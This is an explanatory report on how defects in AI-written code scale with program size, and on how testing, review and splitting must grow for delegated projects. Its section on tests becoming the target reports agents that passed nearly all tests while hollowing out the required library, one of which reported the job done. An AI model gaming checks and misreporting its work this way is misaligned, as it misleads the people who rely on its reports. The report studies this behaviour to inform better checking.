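The agents were much better at building the programs than at testing them. Their tests commonly covered a program's main features but left out unusual cases and combinations of inputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a search command with only one file, so its tests missed a faulty version that ignored a second file. One of Opus 5's tests checked only that a generated script was long and mentioned some commands, so it missed a faulty version that produced a script for the wrong shell. Some of the tests for `less` were superficial in the same way.

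The tests also caught a smaller share of the faults when the specification had more sections. The correlation was weak for Opus 5 (−0.16) and moderate for GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.42). This share may therefore fall less for stronger agents as programs grow, but two models are not enough to establish this.

The utilities project relied on official documentation, which is a much worse basis for tests than a detailed specification. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught 25.5% of the faulty versions when it worked from the detailed specification, but only 4.0% when it worked from the developers' documentation. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because an agent can't test a requirement that the documentation never mentions. But the manual for `less` did describe the eleven options, so incomplete documentation doesn't explain why the tests missed them.

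### More audits for larger programs

Small utilities such as `ptx` (1,582 lines) and `tac` (412 lines) needed a few audits against the documentation, while `make` (14,378 lines) needed more than 20. The smallest utilities needed one or two security audits, and `make` needed 14. Some of the documentation audits of `make` may have been repeat checks after security repairs, so the two counts may partly overlap. The larger programs also took longer to write, with hundreds of saved changes for `less` and `make`.

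Each audit of a large program also covers more code. If an agent reads the whole program every time, one or two security audits of tac cover about 400 to 800 lines, and 14 audits of make cover about 200,000. That is 240 to 490 times as much reading for 35 times the code, so the amount of reading grows as program length to the power of about 1.5 to 1.7. This estimate is rough because it comes from two very different programs. Makefiles are written in a small programming language, so make would probably need more checking than tac even if they were the same length.

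A larger program should need somewhat more audits even if each one is equally effective. Suppose tac starts with 2 serious defects, make starts with 35 times as many (70), and each audit removes half of those that remain. Tac has 0.5 left on average after two audits, and make reaches about the same level after seven. If make needs 14 audits to reach that level, each one must remove only about 30% of the remaining defects. A team that stopped after two audits of each program would then leave 34 defects in make, 69 times as many as in tac.

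An audit of a large program might achieve less for several reasons. Agents often repaired one instance of a mistake and overlooked others like it. In the utility less, one audit led to the repair of a place where the program failed to close a file, the next audit found three more, and an audit two rounds after that found the last. Repairs also broke features that had worked before. Some audit findings were wrong. One audit of grep flagged a negative limit on the number of matching lines as a defect, although the manual says that a negative number means no limit. An agent changed this behavior, and the change was reversed after the next audit.

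### Defects that scale in different directions

Crash defects and missing behaviour can therefore scale in opposite directions in the same set of programs. The agents' `less` has no known crashes or hangs in 19,582 lines, but eleven of its options still did nothing after the audits. Their `ptx` has one crash and one hang in 1,582 lines, and the researchers report no missing options. Fuzzing alone would make `less` seem more trustworthy than `ptx`.

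The evidence that missing behaviour grows faster than code is weaker than the evidence that crash density doesn't rise. The researchers counted crashes and hangs in all ten programs, but they mention missing features only as they came across them, mostly in less, make and grep. They also tested make on real software, which is a much harder test than a small utility would allow. Larger programs also have more features to leave out, so the share that is missing could be the same at every size. Checking that every documented option in all ten programs changes the result as the manual describes would give a count of missing features to compare with the crashes.

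## AI-written code in working repositories and million-line projects

The ten rewritten utilities had no regular users. If they had, someone would probably have noticed sooner that some options did nothing. AI now also writes much of the code that people rely on every day. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI produced 29% of newly submitted code at Google in April 2025 and 69% in March 2026, counting only code whose origin Google's tools had recorded. The users and maintainers of such software find defects that no test suite anticipated, but they don't record them in a uniform way. Researchers therefore mostly count traces such as warnings from automated tools, later edits and repairs.

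### More defects or more code

Reports that AI causes more bugs are hard to interpret because AI also increases the amount of code. Suppose a team makes 10 changes a month, each 50 lines long, and leaves 2 defects per thousand lines. If it uses an agent to make 20 changes of 100 lines at the same defect rate, its monthly defects rise from 1 to 4.

| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
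| Lines added per month | 500 | 2,000 |
| Defects per change | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Defects per month | 1 | 4 |
| Defects per KLOC | 2 | 2 |

Defects per change have doubled and defects per month have quadrupled, although the code is no worse. Program size may also matter, since an agent that changes a larger system has more places to overlook, as in Lolbench. To find out whether defects grow faster than code, a study would have to separate the effects of the size of each change, the amount of change per month and the size of the program. Most studies isolate at most one of these.

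### C++ code at Google

Tran and colleagues had unusually good data on authorship because Google's tools record which characters come from AI as a programmer works, so this doesn't have to be inferred later. They studied 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026, and examined 10.46 million lines of C++ in more detail. They counted everything from short completions to the work of agents as AI-generated.

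| Measure | AI-generated relative to human-written | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed (median) | 2.7 times (89 against 33) | change |
| Review comments | 1.39 times | change |
| Objections that block a change | 1.92 times | change |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times | change |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times | change |
| Changes later undone | about 0.9 times | change |
| Warnings about correctness and safety | 0.94 times | KLOC |
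| Warnings about wasted computing | 1.23 times | KLOC |

Sanitizers detect mistakes such as invalid memory access while a program runs, so their findings are the closest thing here to a count of defects. AI-generated changes have about 1.3 times as many findings, but they are also typically 2.7 times as long. This suggests fewer findings per line, but only roughly, because the ratio isn't adjusted for other differences and the median length is a poor guide to the very large changes that contain much of the code. Developers undo few changes, but this is weaker evidence because they usually undo a change when it causes visible trouble, which hidden defects don't.

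Reviewers' objections per change nearly doubled, but if the typical change is 2.7 times as long, they raised about 30% fewer objections per line. This could mean either that AI-generated code has less to object to, or that reviewers read each line of a long change less carefully. In the second case, more defects per line would get through review as changes get longer, even if the code were equally good.

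Dividing warnings by lines removes the effect of size only if the scaling exponent is 1. If defects grow with the length of a change to the power of 1.25, then of two equally careful authors, the one whose changes are 2.7 times as long would have 28% more defects per line. At an exponent of 0.8, that author would have 18% fewer. A ratio of 0.94 could therefore mean that AI-generated code is better or worse than human-written code of the same length.

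AI-generated code also wasted more computing. Over the year, processor use by mostly AI-written functions grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for human-written functions. Ordinary tests don't detect this because a slow function still returns the right answer. The study was written entirely by employees of Google, which also develops AI models, using data that outsiders can't check.

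### Warnings in open-source code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments in which developers credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". To account for size, they compared the functions and files these comments describe with older code from the same project, in the same language and usually within 20% of the same length.

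CodeQL, a static analyser, raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human-written code. About half of the alerts were for unused or ineffective code, which is often harmless. Excluding these, the rates were roughly 5.6 and 6.6. The most serious alerts were about equally common in both, at 0.51 and 0.52 per thousand lines.

Although the AI-assisted code had fewer warnings, developers changed it more often over the next 90 days and were slightly more likely to make a change they described as a fix. Matching by length makes it impossible to see how defect density varies with length. A developer who credits ChatGPT in a comment has usually chosen a particular piece of code and may have checked it, which is quite different from letting an agent write a whole program.

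A larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) in 6,299 projects. Liu and colleagues ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit and attributed 484,366 new issues to AI. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. The AI-written commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added.

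Only 28,931 of the issues, or 6%, concerned correctness. They came from 1,650 commits, about 18 per commit. Of these issues, 82% were uses of a name the program had never defined. A single missing definition can cause a warning wherever the name appears, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much smaller. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of bug repairs by agents, also found new code that didn't fit the code around it. Nearly half of the detected bugs were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function.

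Such mismatches make up so much of these counts partly because static analysers are good at finding them. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, among the kinds most often reported in published research. Static analysers miss most functional bugs.

Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the issues remained in the latest versions of the projects. The share didn't fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% after that. This pattern resembles BOBA-Bench, where agents either fixed a mistake soon after making it or left it in place. Some issues may have disappeared only because someone deleted the code, and the older commits may come from different kinds of project than the newer ones.

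If a constant share of issues survives, the number left in the code grows in proportion to the number introduced. But Liu and colleagues count issues per commit, and do not adjust for lines of code or compare the counts with those for human commits. Their total of nearly half a million issues therefore mainly reflects how much code AI writes.

### Projects before and after they adopted AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with changes in similar projects without Cursor over the same months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42% in the projects that adopted Cursor. These projects also added much more code at first, but this effect disappeared after two months.

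He and colleagues then tested whether the extra warnings came from extra code. In a second model, which accounted for the size of the program and its warnings in the previous month, Cursor had practically no effect on warnings, with an estimated decrease of 1% and a 95% interval from about 7% fewer to 6% more. Complexity still rose by 9%. They conclude that faster growth explains a large part of the increase in warnings, and that projects growing equally fast without Cursor might have accumulated just as many.

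This conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their first analysis, which also controlled for lines of code. If that control worked, growth alone shouldn't have produced a 30% increase. A third method, which estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted Cursor in each month, gives 10% fewer warnings, with an interval from about 30% fewer to 14% more. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results because the estimates differ so much between methods. The 30% figure should not be quoted as a rise in defects.

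Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the first method to 518 projects that had begun to accept changes from autonomous coding agents. Their summary gives increases of about 18% in warnings and 39% in cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. These figures are close to the averages of two quite different groups of projects:

| | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | AI editor already in use (117 projects) |
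|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Cognitive complexity is a total for the whole program, so it grows with the amount of code even if no function becomes harder to read. This could explain part of the increase in the first group, which wrote far more code. It is a less likely explanation for the second group, which wrote no more than before. However, complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before the group adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

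Even a real rise in complexity may not mean more defects, since simplifying the agents' code in SlopCodeBench's small programs hardly affected its correctness.

### Repairs and later edits

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, come closer to counting defects. They looked for pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project, that repaired a mistake in an earlier pull request. Two people labelled a sample of the possible repairs, and a language model labelled the rest. The model's labels agreed with human labels about as well as the two people's labels agreed with each other.

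Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' accepted pull requests needed such a repair (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.3% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is the best evidence here that agents' changes have more defects that people later find, but the comparison isn't adjusted for the size of the changes, so it doesn't show that they have more defects per line. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' pull requests were smaller than people's. If that is also true of these projects, the difference per line would be larger than the difference per pull request. If agents' changes were instead longer, as AI-generated changes were at Google, the difference per line would be smaller.

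A repair also requires somebody to notice the defect. In 70% of cases, the agent that made the original change also made the repair. If agents recheck their work more often than people do, or if people watch agents more closely, better checking could partly explain a higher number of repairs. Defects that nobody found within 30 days are missing from both groups.

Among the agents' own pull requests, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair, even when they changed the same number of files. Work that takes many attempts is probably difficult, and difficult work is more likely to contain mistakes. A high number of commits is a useful warning sign for a reviewer, but it measures effort more than size.

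Other researchers have measured quality by how long a line lasts before someone edits it, and have reached contradictory results. To find out why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For the autonomous agent Devin, the result depended on whether each line counted as independent evidence. When it did, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 still showed this after the researchers accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project, and randomly shuffled labels produced about as many.

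Any attempt to measure the scaling exponent in real projects would have the same problem, because lines in one project share its developers, tests and users. Measuring it would require many AI-written programs of different sizes, and none of these studies was designed to compare such programs.

### Programs of a million lines

The largest known agent-written programs are about ten times as long as Claude's C compiler. In January 2026, Cursor described an experiment in which hundreds of agents built a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines in 1,000 files. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), some agents planned the work and divided it into tasks, others wrote the code, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

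The browser, called FastRender, could display real websites. Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, told R&D World that the agents had produced about 1.3 million lines in six days and that the browser could open Google's home page, although there were "a lot of bugs at the end". Willison (2026) tried the browser and published screenshots, then interviewed the engineer behind the project in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. These accounts show that the program worked to some extent, but displaying a few pages tests very little of a browser. Outsiders could test FastRender much as Regehr tested the compiler, because its source code is public and they can compare the pages it displays with those in other browsers.

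Cursor also reports that new agents could still understand the code and make progress despite its size. But agents can make progress while adding defects. Comparing how often their changes failed early and late in the week would give much better evidence of whether defects became more common as the code grew.

The browser's files are also unusually long, averaging more than 1,000 lines, compared with about 300 for Claude's C compiler and about 120 for Eclipse. The exponent within files hardly mattered for Eclipse because it grew by adding files, but it would matter for the browser if its files got longer as it grew.

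In another of Cursor's experiments, agents replaced the framework behind the user interface of its own editor. Over three weeks, they added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automated tests and early checks, but Cursor wrote that it still needed careful review.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes OpenAI's largest published example of AI-written code, a product that a small team of engineers built over five months without writing any code by hand. InfoQ (2026) gives its size as roughly a million lines. The engineers wrote instructions and gave feedback, while agents reproduced bugs, proposed repairs and checked the results. Lopopolo, an engineer at the company, estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The product had daily users inside OpenAI and some outside testers.

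That total isn't comparable with the size of the compiler or the browser, because the agents' work also included tests, documentation, configuration files and internal tools. If only half of the million lines were part of the product, its defect density would be twice the figure calculated from the full line count.

Lopopolo says the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", so its users did find defects. They also had far more time to find them than anyone had with the browser, whose agents wrote about 30 times as many lines per day. A million lines that grew over five months of daily use may therefore contain many fewer hidden defects than a million written in a week, even if the agents made just as many mistakes.

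Neither company appears to have published a defect count, and descriptions such as "a lot of bugs" are compatible with almost any scaling exponent. Most people would call either 100 or 1,000 bugs a lot. In 1.3 million lines, 100 bugs would be 0.08 per thousand lines, slightly below the 0.11 that Regehr's tests exposed in Claude's C compiler, while 1,000 would be 0.77. If the browser and the compiler were otherwise comparable and people had tested them equally hard, 100 bugs would imply an exponent of about 0.86, and 1,000 would imply about 1.76.

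## How checking must grow with the size of a delegated project

A team that delegates a large program can put an upper bound on how often it fails, even without being able to list its hidden defects. The simplest bound comes from a long run of random tests without a failure. If a program fails on a share p of its inputs, it passes all n random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

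After its 11 repairs, Claude's C compiler translated about 200,000 random YARPGen programs correctly, which puts its failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000. But this bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo note in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that testers should use each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 200,000 test programs use some feature, but half of all real programs do. The tests then show only that the failure rate for programs with that feature is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Across all real programs, the bound is 0.075%, 50 times the original.

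The 3/n rule depends only on the number of tests, so a clean run of 200,000 tests puts the same upper limit on the failure rate of a million-line program as on that of a 1,000-line one. The larger program still takes more work to check, because it has more defects that make tests fail, and the team has to find and repair them before it can get a clean run.

### Testing time and the number of defects

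Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, worked out a worst case for how often a program still fails after a given amount of testing. Suppose a defect causes failures at an average rate r, and testers repair it the first time it does. The chance that it survives testing for a time t is e^(−rt). A defect can cause failures later only if it survives, so the average failure rate it adds after testing is

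r × e^(−rt)

This is small for defects that cause frequent failures, because testers have almost certainly found them, and for defects that cause very rare failures, because they hardly matter.

| Failure rate of the defect | Chance it survives testing | Average failure rate it adds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/t | 90% | 0.09/t |
| 1/t | 37% | 0.37/t |
| 3/t | 5% | 0.15/t |
| 10/t | 0.005% | 0.0005/t |

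After testing for time t, a defect adds the most to the expected failure rate if its own failure rate r is 1/t. It then adds 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, so N defects together add at most N/(et). To keep the expected failure rate below a target f, a team needs to test for at most N/(ef).

The necessary testing time is therefore proportional to the initial number of defects. For example, the agent from the first section leaves 2 defects in a 1,000-line program, and the target could be one failure per 1,000 hours of use.

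| Program | Defects | Testing time, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 2 | 31 days |
| 100,000 lines, b = 1 | 200 | 8.4 years |
| 100,000 lines, b = 1.25 | 632 | 26.5 years |

A team could run 100 copies at once on different inputs, which would shorten the last two to about one month and three months but use the same amount of computing. If the number of hidden defects grows faster than the code, testing also has to grow faster than the code to keep the failure rate from rising.

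The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes every defect has whichever failure rate would leave the program least reliable after testing. Real defects vary widely in how often they cause failures. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a smaller upper limit on the program's failure rate by assuming that the logarithms of the defects' failure rates follow a bell curve. But as long as large and small programs have the same mix of frequent and rare defects, the program's failure rate after a given amount of testing is still proportional to N.

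Other assumptions are too optimistic. One is that repairs never cause new defects, but the agents in BOBA-Bench broke more of their earlier work when they made repairs. Another is that someone notices every failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows that if a defect causes d failures before anyone repairs it, testing takes d times as long, so a weak oracle, which misses failures, lengthens testing. If ten times the code has 17.8 times the defects (b = 1.25) and each defect causes twice as many failures before anyone repairs it, the larger program needs about 36 times the testing.

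Bishop and Bloomfield also calculate the lowest possible chance that a program will run without failure after testing for as long as it was tested. This is 75% if the program had one defect when testing began, 24% if it had five and, by the same formula, less than one in a million if it had 50. A month of testing therefore gives little assurance of a month of failure-free use if the program started with dozens of defects.

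The odds are much better if the program probably has no defects. If there is a 90% chance that it is perfect and a 10% chance that it has a single defect, it has at least a 97.5% chance of running without failure for as long as the test lasted, and at least a 90% chance of never failing. Good reasons to believe that a small, critical component is flawless can justify more confidence than any practical amount of testing.

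### What testing can't reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined software for aircraft and nuclear plants, which must usually have a failure chance between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

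Finding and repairing defects along the way doesn't solve this. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, six repairs reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If later repairs reduced it at the same pace, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the defect fixed by the last repair would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Mathematical proof is one way to avoid the problem because it covers every possible input. But it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and anything outside that statement remains unproved. Random testing exposed six defects in the compiler CompCert, all in the part its proof didn't cover. Sion and April recommend proof where a requirement is critical and the code suits it. For a large delegated project, that probably means proving a small core, such as the code that decides who may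 read a document, and testing everything else.

Few delegated projects need to meet aircraft reliability standards. One failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable for an internal tool, and a team can measure that rate.

### How agents' success falls with task length

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves, in hours of a human expert's time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Until recently, METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few long tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the updated set has longer tasks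 and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the task length the best models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most delegated work. Ord's first model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, gives a rough idea of what a 40-hour horizon means at higher standards:

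| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

The last two rows are the least reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If so, an agent with a 1% failure rate on half-hour tasks may fail nearly as often on three-minute ones, and cutting the work into tiny pieces won't make each piece much less likely to fail.

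Retrying also helps less than the model implies. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have automatic checks, and agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. If these tasks take three hours on average, the same constant-rate model puts the 50% horizon at about 2.7 hours, a fifteenth of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates an even larger gap at 80% success, where METR-style extrapolations give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one.

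The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). If both kinds of task took equally long, the agents' hourly failure rate was about six times as high on the coding tasks. A team that has learned to trust an agent with one kind of work therefore has little reason to trust it equally with another.

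Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. These interventions are a form of checking, so the success rate for such tasks reflects the combined performance of the agents and their supervisors.

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tested AI agents on whole projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as porting the server software Kubernetes to Rust or building a copy of the chat service Slack. None of the 13 combinations of model and agent completed 30% of its attempts. A common cause of failure was that agents didn't check their own work well enough to notice that it was wrong. The agents had only 2 to 10 hours, and newer models have since overtaken the best ones tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

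All of these success rates also overstate reliability, because work that counts as a success has only passed some check and may still contain hidden defects.

### Tests that become the target

Giving an agent more tests is the easiest way to improve its work, but the agent may then build only what the tests measure. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to recreate a data table, originally written with the React framework, as a library for another framework, Angular. Other programmers were meant to be able to use the library in their own applications. Since a library does nothing visible by itself, 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a demonstration page.

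In six runs, the agents couldn't use the tests. They wrote real libraries but passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. In another 12 runs, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, though not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed at least 221 tests. But in seven of the 12, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had put the working code directly into the demonstration page. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and the agent reported the job as done.

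To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library code had been doing nothing. In a Claude Opus 4.7 run with the same perfect score, 12 of the 29 failed.

The tests helped the agents find dozens of missing behaviours, so withholding all of them would be a mistake. The experiment covers only one task and two agents. Telling the agents that the tests were an aid rather than the goal may have helped Claude, which kept its library intact in all three runs with that instruction, but GPT-5.5 ignored it in both runs where it used the tests.

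Sion and April suggest a compromise in which the builder sees the input that caused a failure and the requirement it broke, but never the test itself. The team can then keep a second set of tests for the final decision. That set needs to grow with the project, unlike the held-out sets in SpecBench.

### Agents as reviewers

Another agent could review a million lines that nobody can read, but in BOBA-Bench, agents judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

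No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are wrong, and a strict reviewer rejects 65% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones. The reviewer would catch 6 or 7 wrong changes but also reject 45 correct ones, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistaken.

This test was hard because agents had submitted all the wrong implementations as finished, usually after running their own tests, so the obvious mistakes were already gone. But the less obvious mistakes that remained are the kind a reviewer of agent-written code will mostly see.

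Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues by contrast that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on reviews, and earlier research at Microsoft found that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. As agents write more code, people either become a bottleneck or approve changes because they look plausible and the tests pass. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review each change, while people handle high-risk decisions and cases where the agents are unsure.

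The criticism of human review is convincing, especially for very large programs, but the case for replacing human reviewers with agents is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on how well agents repair known problems, and recognising a faulty program is a different skill from writing a correct one. The agents in TestSuiteBench, for example, were much better at building programs than at exposing faulty ones.

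Monperrus also suggests using several different models so that they don't all miss the same defects. Sion and April tried a verifier from another company, and it caught 85.1% of the planted faults, compared with 95.4% for a fresh instance of the builder's own model. The other model may simply have been less capable, but using a different model evidently doesn't guarantee a better check.

### Agents as testers

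Agents do much better when they only have to find inputs that expose defects and something else supplies the right answer. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five agents problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. For each problem, an agent saw the description and one correct solution, then wrote difficult tests. These tests exposed faults in 906 of the 20,375 programs that the site's official tests had accepted.

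The official tests still caught slightly more of the programs already known to be wrong (93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests). Random tests did far worse than either. The official tests and the agents' tests each find mistakes that the other misses.

Much of the reliability came from the checks on the agents' findings. Xie and colleagues compared each program's output with the outputs of eight accepted solutions, and used slow but simple programs to settle disagreements. They also discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem description didn't allow. Without that step, more than half of the reported defects would have been false.

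Contest problems are short and have exact answers. The closest equivalent for a large program is an older version, a competing product or a detailed specification. An agent rewriting a compiler or a spreadsheet can check its work against one of these, but an agent building a new kind of product may have nothing similar. Real workloads partly fill this gap because they test the combinations that users need. In the agents' version of make, they exposed missing features that many audits had overlooked.

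False alarms also become a larger problem as a test suite grows. In Sion and April's experiment, only about 0.7% of the best verifier's tests were wrong. But a rule that blocked release whenever any test failed would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers fixed a fault in the software that ran the tests. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 contains at least one wrong test about half the time, and a suite of 1,000 almost always does. Someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong, and a project with ten times the tests will require about ten times as many of these decisions.

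Sion and April therefore want people to review an agreed list of requirements, the failures found and a report of what remains unverified. This material grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the number of lines of code. Reviewing it is more realistic than reading all the code, though a larger product usually has more requirements too. People also have to notice when the requirements are wrong. Independent verifiers helped with this by raising at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs.

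### Checking after every step or at the end

The timing of checks matters as well as their number, because later requests fail more often when an earlier mistake has gone unnoticed. In the earlier model of BOBA-Bench, an agent has a 5% chance of missing a request, and each unrepaired miss doubles the odds of another. Suppose each request has ten tests, and at every check the team runs all the tests so far and repairs everything it finds.

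| When the team checks, over 40 requests | Misses to repair | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| After every request | 2 | 8,200 |
| After every 10 requests | 2.6 | 1,000 |
| After every 20 requests | 4.2 | 600 |
| Only at the end | 10.4 | 400 |

Checking every ten requests gives most of the benefit of checking after every request, with about an eighth of the test runs. If the tests are automatic and quick, running them after every request is better, because when a test fails the agent has only one change to search for the cause. A person who tries out the program by hand could do so every ten requests, or before any request that depends heavily on an earlier one. Cuadron and Gupta give similar advice. Their agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request when told that their work had failed, and 8% to 30% when told nothing.

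Running all the tests after every change makes the total number of test runs grow with the square of the project's length. With 400 requests instead of 40, the total rises from 8,200 to about 802,000. Running only the tests related to the latest change would avoid most of these runs, but it might miss features the change broke elsewhere. Such regressions were the most common kind of first failure in BOBA-Bench.

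A project checked along the way still needs a final check, because each step may pass its own tests while the finished program fails at a task that depends on all the steps.

### When splitting a project helps

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could solve them in parallel. Software that divides into similarly independent parts is much safer to delegate than a single connected program of the same length, but dividing it adds little safety unless someone checks the parts.

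Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour project and fails at a constant rate. If the project is split into 40 one-hour parts, each part succeeds 98.3% of the time, and the chance that all 40 succeed is still 50%. If a perfect check finds every failed part and the agent gets one more attempt at each, the chance of completing the project rises to 98.8%. If the check finds only half of the failed parts, the chance is 70%.

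This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which METR's repeated runs contradict for many tasks. It also assumes that the project works if all its parts do. Forty parts form 780 pairs, and testing each part separately tests none of those pairs. The SQL database in SpecBench failed this way. Desai and colleagues chose projects that are hard to divide, where local changes affect other components.

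Splitting a project into parts is most useful when the parts exchange little information and the team can state exactly what passes between them. An image converter with a separate module for each file format is a better candidate than a database, where nearly every command depends on the others. For a database, it may be safer to first build a small version that connects all the main parts, test it on real tasks, and then extend it.

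When different agents build the parts, there is also a risk that each will leave the checking to the others. One way to reduce this risk would be to make a single agent responsible for testing the connections between parts, with its own tests and access to the whole program.
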